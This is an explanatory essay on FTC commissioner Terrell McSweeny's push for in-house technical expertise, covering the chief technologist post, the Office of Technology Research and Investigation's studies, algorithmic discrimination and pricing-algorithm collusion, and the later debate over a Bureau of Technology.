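# Terrell McSweeny on technical expertise at the FTC and the Office of Technology Research and Investigation

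## The FTC, its chief technologist and the research office of 2015

Terrell McSweeny was a Democratic commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from April 2014 to April 2018. She argued that the agency could not police algorithms and digital markets without computer scientists, engineers and data scientists on its own staff, working beside its lawyers and economists. The FTC already had a few such technologists. One was the chief technologist, in the chair's office, and from March 2015 others worked in a small research group, the Office of Technology Research and Investigation (OTRI, which the FTC also called OTech).

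### The agency and the commissioner

The FTC, created in 1914, protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices and enforces competition law. Its Bureaus of Consumer Protection, Competition, and Economics do most of the work. The agency is led by up to five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president also picks the chair, who runs the agency's administration. An ordinary commissioner votes on cases and has a small personal staff, mostly lawyers, but does not decide how the agency is organised.

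Steven Bellovin (2013), in *Life Amidst the Lawyers*, a talk about his year as the agency's chief technologist, described the FTC as primarily an enforcement body whose work is mostly reactive. It uses complaints to find patterns of abuse, investigates a company and usually settles with it. With a few exceptions, it does not write regulations. The exception he named in technology is COPPA, the law on children's privacy online. The FTC generally could not fine a company for a first offence, only for breaking an earlier settlement.

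So technical standards tend to emerge one case at a time. The FTC alleged that hackers had broken into the hotel company Wyndham three times in less than two years, causing $10.6 million in fraud losses, because Wyndham "failed to use readily available security measures". No general rule listed those measures, so the agency's staff had to work out what a competent engineer would have done and then persuade a court that doing less was unfair or deceptive. Wyndham disputed the FTC's authority to bring such a case and lost on appeal in 2015.

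McSweeny's background was in law and policy rather than engineering. Georgetown Law's biographical page, *Terrell McSweeny*, lists senior posts in the Senate, the White House and the Justice Department. She advised President Obama and Vice President Biden on domestic policy from January 2009 to February 2012, then became chief counsel for competition policy in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. After the FTC, she became a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling.

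### What the chief technologist controlled

The chief technologist was part of the chair's office and was responsible for advising the chair on any case that involved technology, including antitrust cases, scams and security breaches. As chief technologist, Bellovin also advised other commissioners when they asked, and he spent much of his time with the bureau's privacy lawyers, whom he trained in cryptography, security practice and how companies develop software. He analysed the causes of some breaches and did some data analysis, but rarely worked on a case in depth.

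Bellovin's best example of his influence is the revision of the COPPA rules. The chairman favoured an approach that, by Bellovin's account, did not fit how the web works. Bellovin wrote a memo explaining the problem and proposing an alternative, and in his own judgement "the eventual rule got it right". He gave no details of either approach. He also described the limits of the post. His role was advisory, he had to persuade someone else to act to get anything done, and there were things he wanted to do but could not.

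Five people held the post up to 2016, most of them academics on loan:

- Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was the first. The FTC had him as a part-time consultant before he started full time in January 2011.
- Bellovin, from Columbia, replaced him on 4 September 2012, as the FTC (2012) announced.
- Latanya Sweeney, who ran a data privacy lab at Harvard, served from January to September 2014.
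- Ashkan Soltani, an independent privacy researcher, followed her. The FTC later dated his term from September 2014 to December 2015, though the notice in the Benton Institute's *Federal Trade Commission Appoints Ashkan Soltani as Chief Technologist* had him arriving in November.
- Lorrie Cranor, of Carnegie Mellon, took over in January 2016, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Appoints Lorrie Cranor Chief Technologist* (2015).

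Sweeney stayed about eight months, and nobody on the list before Cranor stayed two full years. An adviser who has no staff and is due to return to a university can write a good memo, but can't easily run a long study or follow an investigation from start to finish.

### A research office inside one bureau

The FTC created OTRI to try to supply some of that expertise. The office grew out of the Mobile Technology Unit, which the Bureau of Consumer Protection set up in 2012 to deal with phones and apps. Password Protected's *FTC Launches Office of Technology Research and Investigation* (2015) mentions the unit's reports on privacy in children's apps and on mobile shopping. It was tiny, with one technologist, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Starts Up New Tech Research Office*.

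The bureau's director, Jessica Rich, announced the replacement on 23 March 2015. Rich led the creation of the office, as the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Jessica Rich* records. The chair at the time was Edith Ramirez, who had appointed Rich in 2013. McSweeny promoted the office and recruited help for its work, but she did not create it.

Kristin Cohen, who had been running the Mobile Technology Unit, became OTRI's first head. The FTC asked the office to study network-connected cars, homes and everyday objects; new payment methods; privacy and the security of personal data; big data; and algorithmic transparency. Algorithmic transparency, which here means finding out how software makes decisions that affect people, is the subject closest to McSweeny's later concerns.

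The FTC also wanted to hire a full-time research coordinator, a fellow trained in both technology and policy for a two-year appointment, and summer interns, Aaron Boyd reported for *Federal Times*. The first round of applications closed on 3 April, eleven days after the announcement. Because the fellowship and internships were temporary, the plan added staff faster than it added institutional memory, but the office later gained a research director with a doctorate in computer science.

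OTRI was part of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, and its mandate covered "all facets" of the consumer protection mission. The mandate did not extend to mergers or price fixing, which belong to the Bureau of Competition.

Commentators disagreed about what the office would do. The writer at PYMNTS wondered what it could do beyond issuing reports, since the FTC mostly pursued companies that had misrepresented their practices. That description is a bit too narrow, because the Wyndham complaint also alleged unfairness. Mondaq's *FTC Creates Office Of Technology Research & Investigation* predicted that businesses would soon see OTRI trying out enforcement actions of its own. In practice, the bureau's lawyers continued to handle the cases, with help from OTRI's staff.

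### Studies, casework and training

The FTC described three kinds of work for the office: independent studies, technical help for the bureau's investigators and attorneys, and training. Of these, only the studies left much of a public record.

The most thorough of the early studies concerns cross-device tracking, which means working out that a phone, a laptop and a tablet belong to the same person. *Cross-Device Tracking* (Brookman, Rouge and colleagues, 2017), written by four OTRI staff members, explained two main ways to do it. A tracking company can infer the link from circumstantial evidence, such as two devices repeatedly using the same home internet address. Or it can match a definite identifier, such as an email address that someone enters on both devices. Companies can match email addresses without sharing them by exchanging hashes, scrambled strings that are always the same for the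 same input.

The team set up two virtual computers that looked from outside like separate machines on one home network. They created accounts with Google, Yahoo, Facebook and Microsoft for a fictional person, then visited 100 websites, the top 20 each for games, sports, news, shopping and reference. They made four passes, two per machine. On the first pass they opened an account at every site that allowed it, and on the second they logged in to those accounts from the other machine. On the last two they browsed without actively logging in. Software from Princeton recorded what each site sent and to whom.

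They found 861 outside domains that received data from both machines. Sixteen of the 100 sites passed an email address or username, plain or hashed, to a total of 60 third-party domains. They then read the sites' privacy policies and found that three of the 100 explicitly discussed letting outside companies track people across devices.

The 861 figure counts the domains that were in a position to link the two machines. Brookman and colleagues could not show that any particular company had done so, because the linking happens on the companies' own servers, where no browser can observe it. A tracking cookie with the same value on both machines would have been conclusive. They found none, but a company could match the machines without one. Two smaller problems were that the study made only four passes and that a coding error lost the data for two sites. The study does firmly establish the gap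 in disclosure, since a user who read all 100 policies would have learned almost nothing about the practice.

In a second study, OTRI staff examined what happens to stolen personal data once it is public. Tina Yeung and Dan Salsburg describe the study in their slides, *Tracking the Use of Leaked Consumer Data*. Staff invented about 100 consumers, each with a name, address, phone number, email account, password and a means of payment, such as a credit card number or a bitcoin wallet. They posted the data twice on a website like those where thieves share stolen credentials, then logged every attempt to use it.

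| | Week before posting | First posting | Second posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the post | none | about 100 | about 550 |
| Time to first attempt | n/a | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| Access attempts in the week | 1 | 119 | 1,108 |

Attempted card charges came to $12,825.53 over the two weeks, including repeated tries and preauthorisations. The largest was $2,697.75 at a clothing website. The quiet week beforehand is convincing evidence that thieves used the data because it had been leaked. The difference between the postings is harder to interpret because a Twitter bot picked up the second one, the format and time of day had changed, and the same data had already been out for a week.

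In February 2023, as the FTC moved OTRI's work into a new agency-wide Office of Technology, Samuel Levine, then the bureau's director, published a retrospective on the FTC's *Business Blog*. *Looking back* omits that caveat, giving the nine minutes as the study's answer without the hour and a half. Levine also recalled a study of 50 online shops with malicious code in their checkout pages, and wrote that fraudsters used the card data "many months after" the purchase attempt. The FTC had earlier reported that thieves used 15 of the cards over 11 months, with the first fraudulent use coming 16 to 240 days after exposure. The longer delays support Levine's point that the harm from a breach can surface late, but "many months" does not describe the shortest ones.

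Not every study found wrongdoing, which counts in the office's favour. In 2020 OTRI staff checked whether large online merchants misused the phone numbers that customers provide to receive login codes. They watched the web traffic and monitored the numbers for two months, and saw no marketing calls or messages and no transfers of the numbers.

There is much less evidence about the technologists' help to investigators. In his retrospective, Levine called it essential and added that "the full story can't be told in detail" because the work was confidential. Bellovin had likewise told his audience that he could not name the cases he had worked on. On OTRI's web page, the FTC listed enforcement actions related to the office's work, including one against the advertising company Turn, but did not explain what the technologists had contributed. The claim that they were essential may well be true,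 but it comes from the bureau that employed them, and no outsider can check it. Levine also credited OTRI with giving the bureau's attorneys a sophisticated understanding of technology, but did not say how many training sessions it held or how many people it trained.

### Las Vegas and the call for outside research

The FTC had so few technologists on staff that it looked for more outside the agency, and McSweeny worked on this herself. In August 2015 she and Soltani went to Las Vegas for the two big hacker and security conferences, Black Hat and DEF CON. It was her second DEF CON. In an hour-long session on 9 August, *How to Hack Government*, McSweeny and Soltani (2015) offered to explain how researchers' skills could inform the agency's investigations and policy.

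Dark Reading reported that at Black Hat the two of them discussed the case against Nomi Technologies, whose sensors let shops track customers by picking up signals from their phones. Nomi had promised that people could opt out in the stores, but the stores offered no way to do it. When they came to how the sensors worked, McSweeny said, "This is where Ashkan helps me understand what is going on," and let him explain. She also told the audience that input from the technical community had been essential in building cases against companies such as Snapchat and Fandango. She was recruiting at the time, so this was probably partly flattery, but she did tie the claim to specific cases.

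McSweeny returned on 5 August 2016 with Cranor and OTRI staff, and this time the request was more detailed. Kerner (2016) reported in *FTC Commissioner Looking for Hackers’ Help With Consumer Privacy* that Cranor wanted research on the security of connected devices, whether people realise they are talking to a bot, virtual reality, and defences against ransomware and malicious advertising. McSweeny said the agency could not solve all these problems "without a lot of partnerships". The FTC also ran PrivacyCon, a conference where academics presented privacy research to its staff, and kept an email address for papers.

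Outside researchers could give the agency leads, evidence and tools. OTRI's tracking study, for example, ran on Princeton software and adapted code that Princeton researchers had published. The FTC did not pay for submissions and reserved the right to make them public. Researchers also faced legal risk. Later in 2016, a new exemption from copyright law allowed good-faith security research on consumer devices, but the FTC noted that the exemption was temporary and did not protect research that broke other laws, such as the federal anti-hacking statute.

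Outsiders also could not see the records on a company's own servers, which Brookman and colleagues had been unable to see. The FTC can demand those records in an investigation. But because investigations are confidential, a volunteer could not help the lawyers interpret them unless the agency took that person on as a technical expert, as it had done with Soltani before he became chief technologist. Someone who emailed in a paper might never learn whether anyone had acted on it.

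## Why McSweeny said the FTC needed its own technologists

McSweeny made her case for in-house technologists in talks and articles between 2016 and 2018. She argued that algorithms can hurt people in ways that show only in the results, and that the lawyers who decide what to do about it need someone to explain the technology. She thought companies should test their own systems, but that an enforcer can't rely on that. She also argued that competition enforcers could miss price fixing that runs through software. Her complaint was mostly that the FTC lacked knowledge, not legal power. Law360's *FTC Has Tools To Regulate Emerging Tech, McSweeny Says* reports that she rejected the idea that the FTC's authority would be hard to apply to things like internet-connected devices.

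### Harms that show only in the results

On 1 February 2016 McSweeny spoke at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She described staplers whose price depended on where the shopper was and career-coaching ads that women didn't see, according to the transcript, Brookings' *Is Information Market Power?* (2016). She said that almost any sensible person would call these problematic, but that it was "very difficult to unpack how that result happened".

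The stapler example comes from a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Its reporters simulated visits to Staples.com from more than 42,000 ZIP codes, according to WORLD's *Only deal in town*. TheBlaze's *Think You're Getting a Good Deal?* (2012) reports that one woman saw a stapler at $15.79 while another, a few miles away, saw it at $14.29. Prices varied for about a third of the more than 1,000 products tested, by about 8% on average, according to newspaper figures quoted in mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (2013). The lower prices went to places within 20 miles of an OfficeMax or Office Depot, and distance from a rival's store appeared to explain more than 90% of the pattern.

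McSweeny misremembered the discount as depending on distance from "a Staples" rather than from a competitor. The difference matters because a discount for shoppers who live near a competitor is roughly what price competition should produce. It still had the ugly side effect of higher prices in rural areas, which are also poorer.

The newspaper's test could not show how Staples set those prices. Someone may have written a rule about rivals' stores, or software may have found the pattern in sales data. According to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*, the companies investigated said that online prices mirrored what physical shops do and reflected local costs. Checking that explanation would require the companies' own records.

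The advertising example is based on a controlled experiment reported in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014). In May 2014, they ran 1,000 automated browsers, half set to female and half to male on Google's ad settings page. They sent all the browsers to the top 100 employment websites, then collected the ads Google showed them on the *Times of India* site. Google showed ads for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

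To check whether the two groups' ads differed, the researchers used 900 of the browsers to train a program to guess a browser's gender setting from its ads. It guessed right for 93% of the remaining 100. Chance alone would produce a result that good less than once in 20,000 tries.

But when the researchers repeated the experiment in July, they found no significant difference, and the coaching ads had almost vanished, falling from 2,170 showings to 48, all to male browsers. McSweeny's summary was also slightly inaccurate. She said the women had got ads unrelated to careers, but the ad most typical of the female group was for a general job-listing service.

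Datta and colleagues could not tell who caused the disparity. The advertiser may have asked for men, or Google's software may have learned that men clicked on the ad more often. Either would give the same counts of 1,852 and 318. Because they changed only the gender setting, they could show that it made the difference, but they could not see the steps in between, which ran on other people's machines. They suggested that the companies or "regulatory bodies with the power to see the internal dynamics" could investigate. This closely matches McSweeny's point, and it comes from computer scientists with no stake in the FTC's budget.

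In January 2016 the FTC warned in a report on big data, FTC (2016), that a model can use variables that work as proxies for race or sex even when its makers are careful. Maureen Ohlhausen, the Republican commissioner at the time, wrote that the report gave "undue credence to hypothetical harms", in a statement quoted in TechFreedom's *FTC's Big Data Report Offers Little Analysis*. She wanted those harms tested with economic reasoning and evidence, as WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Long-Awaited “Big Data” Report* notes. The FTC's report has a good example that supports her side. Black and Latino buyers paid about 2% more than others for new cars offline, but similar prices online, where sellers didn't know who they were.

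Ohlhausen had a point about the size of the harm, since neither of McSweeny's examples measures how much anyone lost, and one relies on a single coaching service in a single month. But someone has to look inside the system to get the evidence Ohlhausen asked for, so the objection strengthens the case for technical staff more than it weakens it.

### Lawyers who do not code

"I do not code, okay; I'm a lawyer by training," McSweeny told the Brookings audience. She said she spent a lot of time having the chief technologists and other technical staff explain to her how a product worked or how a hack had happened. When she resigned two years later, she thanked five attorney advisers and an economist from her own office, but no technologists.

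Lawyers often learn technical subjects and can hire an expert when they get stuck, but they usually bring one in after they have decided that there is a case and which records to demand. A technologist could have improved those decisions. The FTC has defended a similar approach in a post on its website, saying that it starts on each new technology with "tried-and-true tools" and that its investigators already review technical documents expertly. But it counted OTRI's technologists as part of that expertise, so its argument was that it had enough technologists, not that it could do without them. In 2023, by contrast, the FTC wrote that it could not "rely solely on a case-by-case approach to engaging experts".

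The most telling evidence comes from Bruce Hoffman, director of the Bureau of Competition, who was wary of new enforcement. Opening a day of FTC hearings on algorithms and AI on 14 November 2018, he said he read a lot about these technologies but would "confess to understanding almost nothing" about them. The line is in the transcript, the FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018), but not in his published remarks. He also described a conference in Brussels where lawyers debated AI at length and, as far as he could tell, nobody in the room knew how it worked. Some of this was probably modesty, but he ran the bureau that would have to bring the cases.

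### Data ethics by design

McSweeny wanted companies to share the work of testing with the government. At Brookings she proposed "data ethics by design", in which companies would test their algorithms, track the results and respond when an algorithm that looked harmless turned out to treat some group worse. Companies are best placed to do this because they have the code and the data and can rerun the system with one thing changed. Later in 2016, according to MeriTalk, she said companies using AI should also invest in "humans that can explain what this technology is doing". Industry speakers in the same discussion wanted policymakers to wait until AI had done real harm before acting.

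Self-testing leaves a gap that McSweeny did not spell out. If a company discovers that a profitable rule treats women worse and keeps quiet, outsiders must again look for the bias by counting ads. McSweeny said she would "leave the door open" to enforcement, as long as it was "incredibly fact-specific". The FTC's main law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. In its big data report, the FTC said Section 5 may apply to a company that sells analytics to customers it knows, or should know, will use them to discriminate. To prove such a case, the FTC would have to establish what the product did and what its seller could see, and it could not easily rely on the seller for that information.

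### Price fixing by software

McSweeny extended the argument to competition law at Oxford on 22 May 2017. A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends prices from data such as demand, costs and rivals' prices. In *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects*, McSweeny (2017) was concerned that these algorithms might make deliberate price fixing work better, help rivals keep prices high without any agreement, and let sellers charge some groups of customers more.

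McSweeny already had a real case of deliberate price fixing. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged people who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace. The department and the FTC explained the scheme in a joint note, the OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017). One seller set its software to price just below the lowest offer from anyone outside the conspiracy, and another set its software to match the first seller. They kept undercutting outsiders but not each other. The sellers spot-checked prices occasionally, but the scheme was otherwise largely automatic.

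McSweeny acknowledged that people had made that agreement and that ordinary law covered it, calling it "just naked price fixing". But she worried that software makes such schemes more tempting and harder to spot, because it does the tedious work of watching the market and responding to it, and the conspirators have less reason to keep talking.

Tacit collusion, where rivals keep prices high only by reacting to each other, is a harder problem because US law doesn't generally treat it as price fixing. McSweeny described two ways software might bring it about. Competitors might all use the same vendor's program, or their separate programs might move towards higher prices on their own. She cited a model by the economist Bruno Salcedo in which firms that can decode each other's algorithms end up near monopoly prices. The firms in the model left their code readable even when they had the option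 of hiding it. She also mentioned a Danish petrol company that bought AI pricing software after a long price war. In a pilot, stations with the software averaged 5% higher margins, though she pointed out that charging different customers different prices could also explain the increase.

McSweeny called the worry "still largely theoretical". Four days later, the FTC and the Justice Department went further in their joint OECD paper, setting aside AI that makes pricing decisions outside its programming as "too speculative to consider at this time".

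McSweeny was ambivalent about charging different people different prices. Suppose a film costs $20 to screen, and Hannah would pay at most $14 and Emily at most $8. A single price of $14 would bring in $14 and a single price of $8 would bring in $16, so the cinema can cover its costs only by charging Hannah more than Emily. But targeted pricing makes mergers harder to assess. In *The Implications of Algorithmic Pricing for Coordinated Effects Analysis* (2017), an article in *Antitrust* magazine, McSweeny and her adviser Brian O'Dea argued that a merger might raise prices only for certain customers, for example political conservatives. Company-wide figures would not show this increase, and detecting it would cost both the government and the companies more.

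### An illustration: two sellers raise their prices

In this example, which uses invented numbers, sellers A and B offer the same kettle. Each week, a hundred people buy one from whichever seller is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices are equal. Over three weeks, both sellers' prices rise from $10 to $12. At least three different sequences of price changes could have produced this result.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
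|---|---|---|---|
| Price at A and at B | $10 | $11 | $12 |
| Cost per kettle, if a shared supplier raised its price | $7 | $8 | $9 |
| Cost per kettle, if A and B agreed to raise prices | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| Cost per kettle, if each seller's software learned to | $7 | $7 | $7 |

The prices alone don't show which explanation is correct. An economist with the supplier's invoices can tell whether higher costs caused the increase, because the margin would stay at $3 if they did and grow to $5 if they didn't. But the invoices can't distinguish an agreement, which is a crime, from learning, which is generally lawful.

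At $12, each seller earns $250 a week. If B cuts its price to $11, it takes all hundred buyers and earns $400 that week. But if A drops to $10 the next week and B has to follow, both then earn $150 a week, and after three weeks B has made $700 instead of $750. If A's software reacts within minutes, B hardly gains at all. Two programs that try out prices and keep the most profitable ones could therefore learn to settle at $12 without any contact between the sellers.

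The evidence that would tell these apart is inside the companies:

- **Code and settings.** A rule in A's software to undercut everyone except B, and one in B's to match A, would look a lot like the poster case.
- **Logs.** Change logs show who entered a rule and when, which investigators can compare with emails and calls. If the software learned by itself, its logs should show many small trial prices and no instruction to follow the rival.
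- **Documents.** Design notes show what the developers told the software to maximise. If both sellers used one vendor, contracts and sales material may show whether each knew the other had signed up, and whether the vendor used A's private data to set B's prices.

A lawyer can read a company's emails, but it is more of a technologist's job to know that the logs exist and to ask for them before the company deletes them.

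In some markets, economists can do better than this example suggests. Harrington (2024) devised a price test for cases where several firms adopt the same outside company's algorithm. The adopters' average price rises with the number of adopters if they coordinated the decision to adopt, but not if each decided alone. The test needs a varying number of adopters and a list of them, so it doesn't help with A and B.

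Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, modelled online retailers that change prices at different speeds and react automatically to rivals. In their model, simple algorithms could raise prices without collusion. According to *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), one firm with a better algorithm is enough to start the price increases. This makes it more important for someone to read the code, but it also means that an enforcer who looks only for collusion could miss the cause of the higher prices.

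### How well the collusion worry has held up

McSweeny qualified her own worry about collusion in a *Competitive Edge* essay of 13 November 2018. She argued that collusion is unlikely if algorithms quote each person a truly personalised price, because conspirators can hardly punish a cheater whose prices they can't see. In the kettle example, A would never notice B's cut to $11.

The reasoning works for a cartel that has to police its members. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) describes how two firms can coordinate without having to catch cheaters. They set personalised prices using algorithms whose predictions are correlated, and consumers become worse off as the correlation increases. When consumers are more sensitive to price, the firms have an incentive to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for this coordination. The result comes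 from a model and a stylised test with two firms, so it shows that McSweeny's limit can fail but not how often it does.

The description "largely theoretical" has held up less well. CIRANO (2025) reports real cases in which algorithms have produced "collusive-like outcomes". Fisher (2025) argues that when real pricing algorithms lower prices, the cuts don't last. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, cites McSweeny's Oxford speech and discusses RealPage, whose software helps landlords across the US set rents. A RealPage executive, asked about the software's role in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville, said, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly."

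That admission is one executive's opinion, not an estimate of how much of the 14.5% the software caused. RealPage also involves many firms using one vendor, so it offers little evidence on whether separate programs learn to collude. Algorithmic pricing has benefits to weigh against the harm, too. PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* describes some, such as lower labour costs and less waste from better forecasts.

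The best case against McSweeny came from Ohlhausen, by then the FTC's acting chairman, one day after the Oxford speech. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, argued that existing law could handle price-fixing by algorithm. Her test was to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect rivals' confidential pricing plans and tell everyone what to charge, then software probably may not either. Cartels have always operated in secret, and the Justice Department catches them by offering leniency to members who confess early. It had imposed about $11 billion in price-fixing fines since 1997.

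This works well for cases like the posters, where someone has wrongdoing to admit. It doesn't address separate programs that learn to keep prices high, but Ohlhausen would say that this is lawful anyway. She came close to what McSweeny was asking for when she conceded that few people outside a narrow circle of experts understood these tools, and that agencies might have to change how they investigate, as they did when business moved from paper to email.

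In *Competition and Consumer Protection Implications of Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Predictive Analytics*, Hoffman (2018) said the FTC should do its research before making policy. He also questioned what the remedy for tacit collusion could be, asking whether the government should order companies to program their algorithms to behave irrationally. He did not go as far as saying that existing antitrust tools, economists and hired experts are enough, though the FTC's 2018 hearings are sometimes taken as support for that view. The members of the collusion panel that followed him disagreed about how antitrust should respond, according to Brattle's *Pricing Algorithms and Collusion* (2021).

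Hoffman's question about remedies is the harder one for McSweeny. A technologist might prove that two programs learned to hold prices at $12, and the FTC might still have no case. McSweeny and O'Dea thought Section 5 "may be the only current tool available". Mazumdar (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, also favours Section 5 because it can reach collusion without proof of an agreement. He concedes, however, that appeals courts have narrowed it by holding tacit collusion lawful. Hoffman and Ohlhausen both preferred to block mergers that would make such coordination easier, but someone at the agency would still have to judge what the merging companies' software is likely to do.

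### Appeals for resources

McSweeny asked for more technical staff throughout this period. At Brookings she said the toughest thing would be making sure enforcers "continue to have the resources to keep pace". On 1 December 2016, a few weeks after Donald Trump's election, she told communications lawyers that the new administration would be making a mistake if it backed away from bringing technologists into government (McSweeny 2016, *The Challenge of New Technologies at a Time of Transition*). At Oxford she called OTRI "just a first step".

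McSweeny returned to the subject in her resignation statement of 16 April 2018, *Statement of Commissioner Terrell McSweeny*, where she hoped that future commissions would "expand the FTC's use of cutting-edge research and technological expertise". Her article *Psychographics, Predictive Analytics, Artificial Intelligence, & Bots: Is The FTC Keeping Pace?* (2018) opens with reports that data on millions of people had been used, without their knowledge, to train tools for targeting voters. In it, she warns that regulators, and even the platforms, may be badly underestimating the risks of automated technology.

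McSweeny appealed for technologists in the 2016 speech, the Oxford speech and the resignation statement, but she did not say in any of them how many the FTC needed or what they would cost.

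## The proposal for a Bureau of Technology and the office created in 2023

In May 2018, after leaving the FTC, McSweeny said she would like the agency to create a freestanding Bureau of Technology (Miller, 2018, *Standalone FTC tech bureau seen as good idea, but experts spot pitfalls*). This was a big request, because a bureau ranks above an office and the FTC had only three bureaus.

### What McSweeny proposed

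McSweeny wrote at the end of her 13 November 2018 *Competitive Edge* essay on pricing algorithms that the FTC should consider "an independent and fully staffed office for the chief technologist", or even a bureau. She didn't say how many people either would employ, what it would cost or who would run it.

Her reason was that OTRI sat in the Bureau of Consumer Protection, from which she inferred that most of its work and resources went there rather than to competition cases. In the essay, she names no merger or cartel investigation that went wrong for lack of a technologist. Hoffman, who was running the competition bureau, provided better evidence than she did when he admitted the next day that he understood almost nothing about AI.

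McSweeny also cited two examples from abroad. She wrote that Brazil had a technology lab, and that Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's competition chief, had suggested that its competition department write its own algorithms to find out whether companies were colluding. Both examples are weak evidence, because McSweeny gave the Brazilian lab one short sentence that didn't mention its staff or cases, and Vestager had only made a suggestion. They do show that other regulators were considering the use of technologists in competition work, which was missing at the FTC.

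### Four places to put a technologist

Suppose two large retailers that set their prices with software want to merge, and the case goes to the Bureau of Competition. If the FTC has only one technology adviser, in the chair's office, the lawyers can ask for an afternoon of that person's time. If it has a unit like OTRI, they have to borrow someone from another bureau, which has its own cases to run. An agency-wide office can assign a technologist to the merger because its job is to help both bureaus. With a Bureau of Technology, a technologist could join the case routinely, as an economist from the Bureau of Economics does.

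The economists also have the advantage of sending the commissioners their own recommendation, separate from the lawyers'. A Bureau of Technology with the same right could tell the commissioners that the lawyers had misunderstood the software. An office could do this only if the chair wanted it to.

Money and permanence depend on the chair's general powers. Under a reorganisation plan dating from 1950, the chair hires and supervises staff and spends the agency's funds. The full commission approves the heads of major units and decides how to divide the money among major programmes. Applied to the four forms, those rules work out roughly like this:

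| | Lone adviser | Unit inside one bureau | Agency-wide office | Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC example | Chief technologist, from 2011 | OTRI, from 2015 | Office of Technology, from 2023 | None |
| Who directs the staff | The chair directs the adviser, who has no staff | The bureau's director, through managers | The chief technologist, under the chair | A director equal in rank to the other bureau heads |
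| Which cases they reach | Any case, but few in depth | That bureau's cases, and others only on loan | Consumer protection and competition, as the office assigns people | Consumer protection and competition, as routine |
| Who controls the budget | The chair | The bureau's director, out of the bureau's share | The chief technologist day to day, out of what the chair allots | The director, out of the bureau's own share |
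| How a new chair can undo it | Leave the post empty | Have a new bureau director reassign the staff | Stop hiring, or win a commission vote to close it | Stop hiring, or win a vote, unless Congress wrote the bureau into law |

A bureau is harder to ignore than an office, but it is not much harder to abolish if the commission created it without Congress. Only Congress could give it real protection by statute, and even then the FTC chair could leave jobs vacant. McSweeny addressed her proposal to the FTC, so her bureau would not necessarily have had statutory protection.

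### The debate from 2018 to 2021

Miller reported that experts thought the bureau was a good idea but saw pitfalls. Two pitfalls come up repeatedly in testimony to Congress: the cost, and the risk of cutting technologists off from the people who bring cases.

On 18 July 2018, all five commissioners appeared before a U.S. House subcommittee. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, raised McSweeny's suggestion and asked whether the FTC had enough staff to protect privacy. The chairman, Joseph Simons, replied that the agency had "numerous ways of getting the technology help that we need". He listed OTRI, with about eight technologists, as well as outside contractors and workshops where experts briefed the staff.

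Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, then added that she personally supported the bureau but worried that, with the FTC's existing resources, setting it up would mean "taking resources away from other important work". She also backed McSweeny's idea at a think-tank event the same month, describing a bureau that would spot issues across both of the FTC's missions, according to the National Law Review's *Is there a “tech” bureau in the FTC’s future?* (2018).

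Simons understood McSweeny's point but was not yet persuaded that it called for a new bureau. He told the subcommittee that the FTC was "affirmatively evaluating" one and that he didn't know how the review would come out. He said technologists were already embedded in consumer protection, so the question was whether the agency needed a bureau serving the whole commission.

Simons's fullest explanation of how the FTC managed without a Bureau of Technology is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the record of a November 2018 hearing. He wrote that some of the agency's lawyers and investigators had gained technical expertise through their casework. For more complex matters, the FTC hired outside experts to help develop and litigate the case. He said that with more money he would hire more technologists to strengthen privacy and data security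 enforcement. The senator had asked about privacy, so it would be unfair to read too much into that answer. Still, it fits what McSweeny would have predicted, which is that any new technologists would go to consumer protection.

In May 2019 Simons appeared again before the U.S. House of Representatives and said that people at the FTC were already busy, so putting more resources into privacy would probably mean taking them from work such as pursuing scams. He was not talking about the bureau, but the same reasoning applies to it, because eight people who take on a second mission have less time for their first. This is a strong objection to reassigning a tiny staff, but it carries much less weight if the FTC hires more people.

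According to MLex's *Debate erupts over creating separate FTC tech bureau* (2019), the proposed bureau and the chief technologist's job were among the first things Simons looked at after joining the FTC. By January 2020 he had neither a technology bureau nor a chief technologist. The FTC's *Organization Chart* for that month has the same three bureaus as before and lists the chief technologist's post, under the chairman's name, as vacant. It has boxes for eleven offices, including one for the chief privacy officer, but none for technology. The chart doesn't show how long the post had been empty or why, but it shows that the agency could lose a lone adviser without abolishing the post.

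Under Simons, the Bureau of Competition had a new high-tech antitrust task force in 2019, which Next TV's *FTC's Simons* mentions in its report of a Senate budget hearing. The task force later became the bureau's Technology Enforcement Division. It met part of McSweeny's complaint at much less cost than a new bureau, since competition lawyers now had colleagues who specialised in tech companies. But those specialists were not necessarily technologists, and the team still needed someone who could read code.

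The Lincoln Network, a technology policy group that lobbied Senate appropriators for ten to fifteen new technologists, offered a different design. In its *Building Technical Expertise in the Federal Trade Commission* (2019), Ryan Radia proposed spreading the technologists through all three existing bureaus, close to the people working on cases. He thought the chief technologist's role had been to highlight industry-wide issues rather than to advise on particular cases. That is a little harsh, since Bellovin did advise on cases as chief technologist, though rarely in depth.

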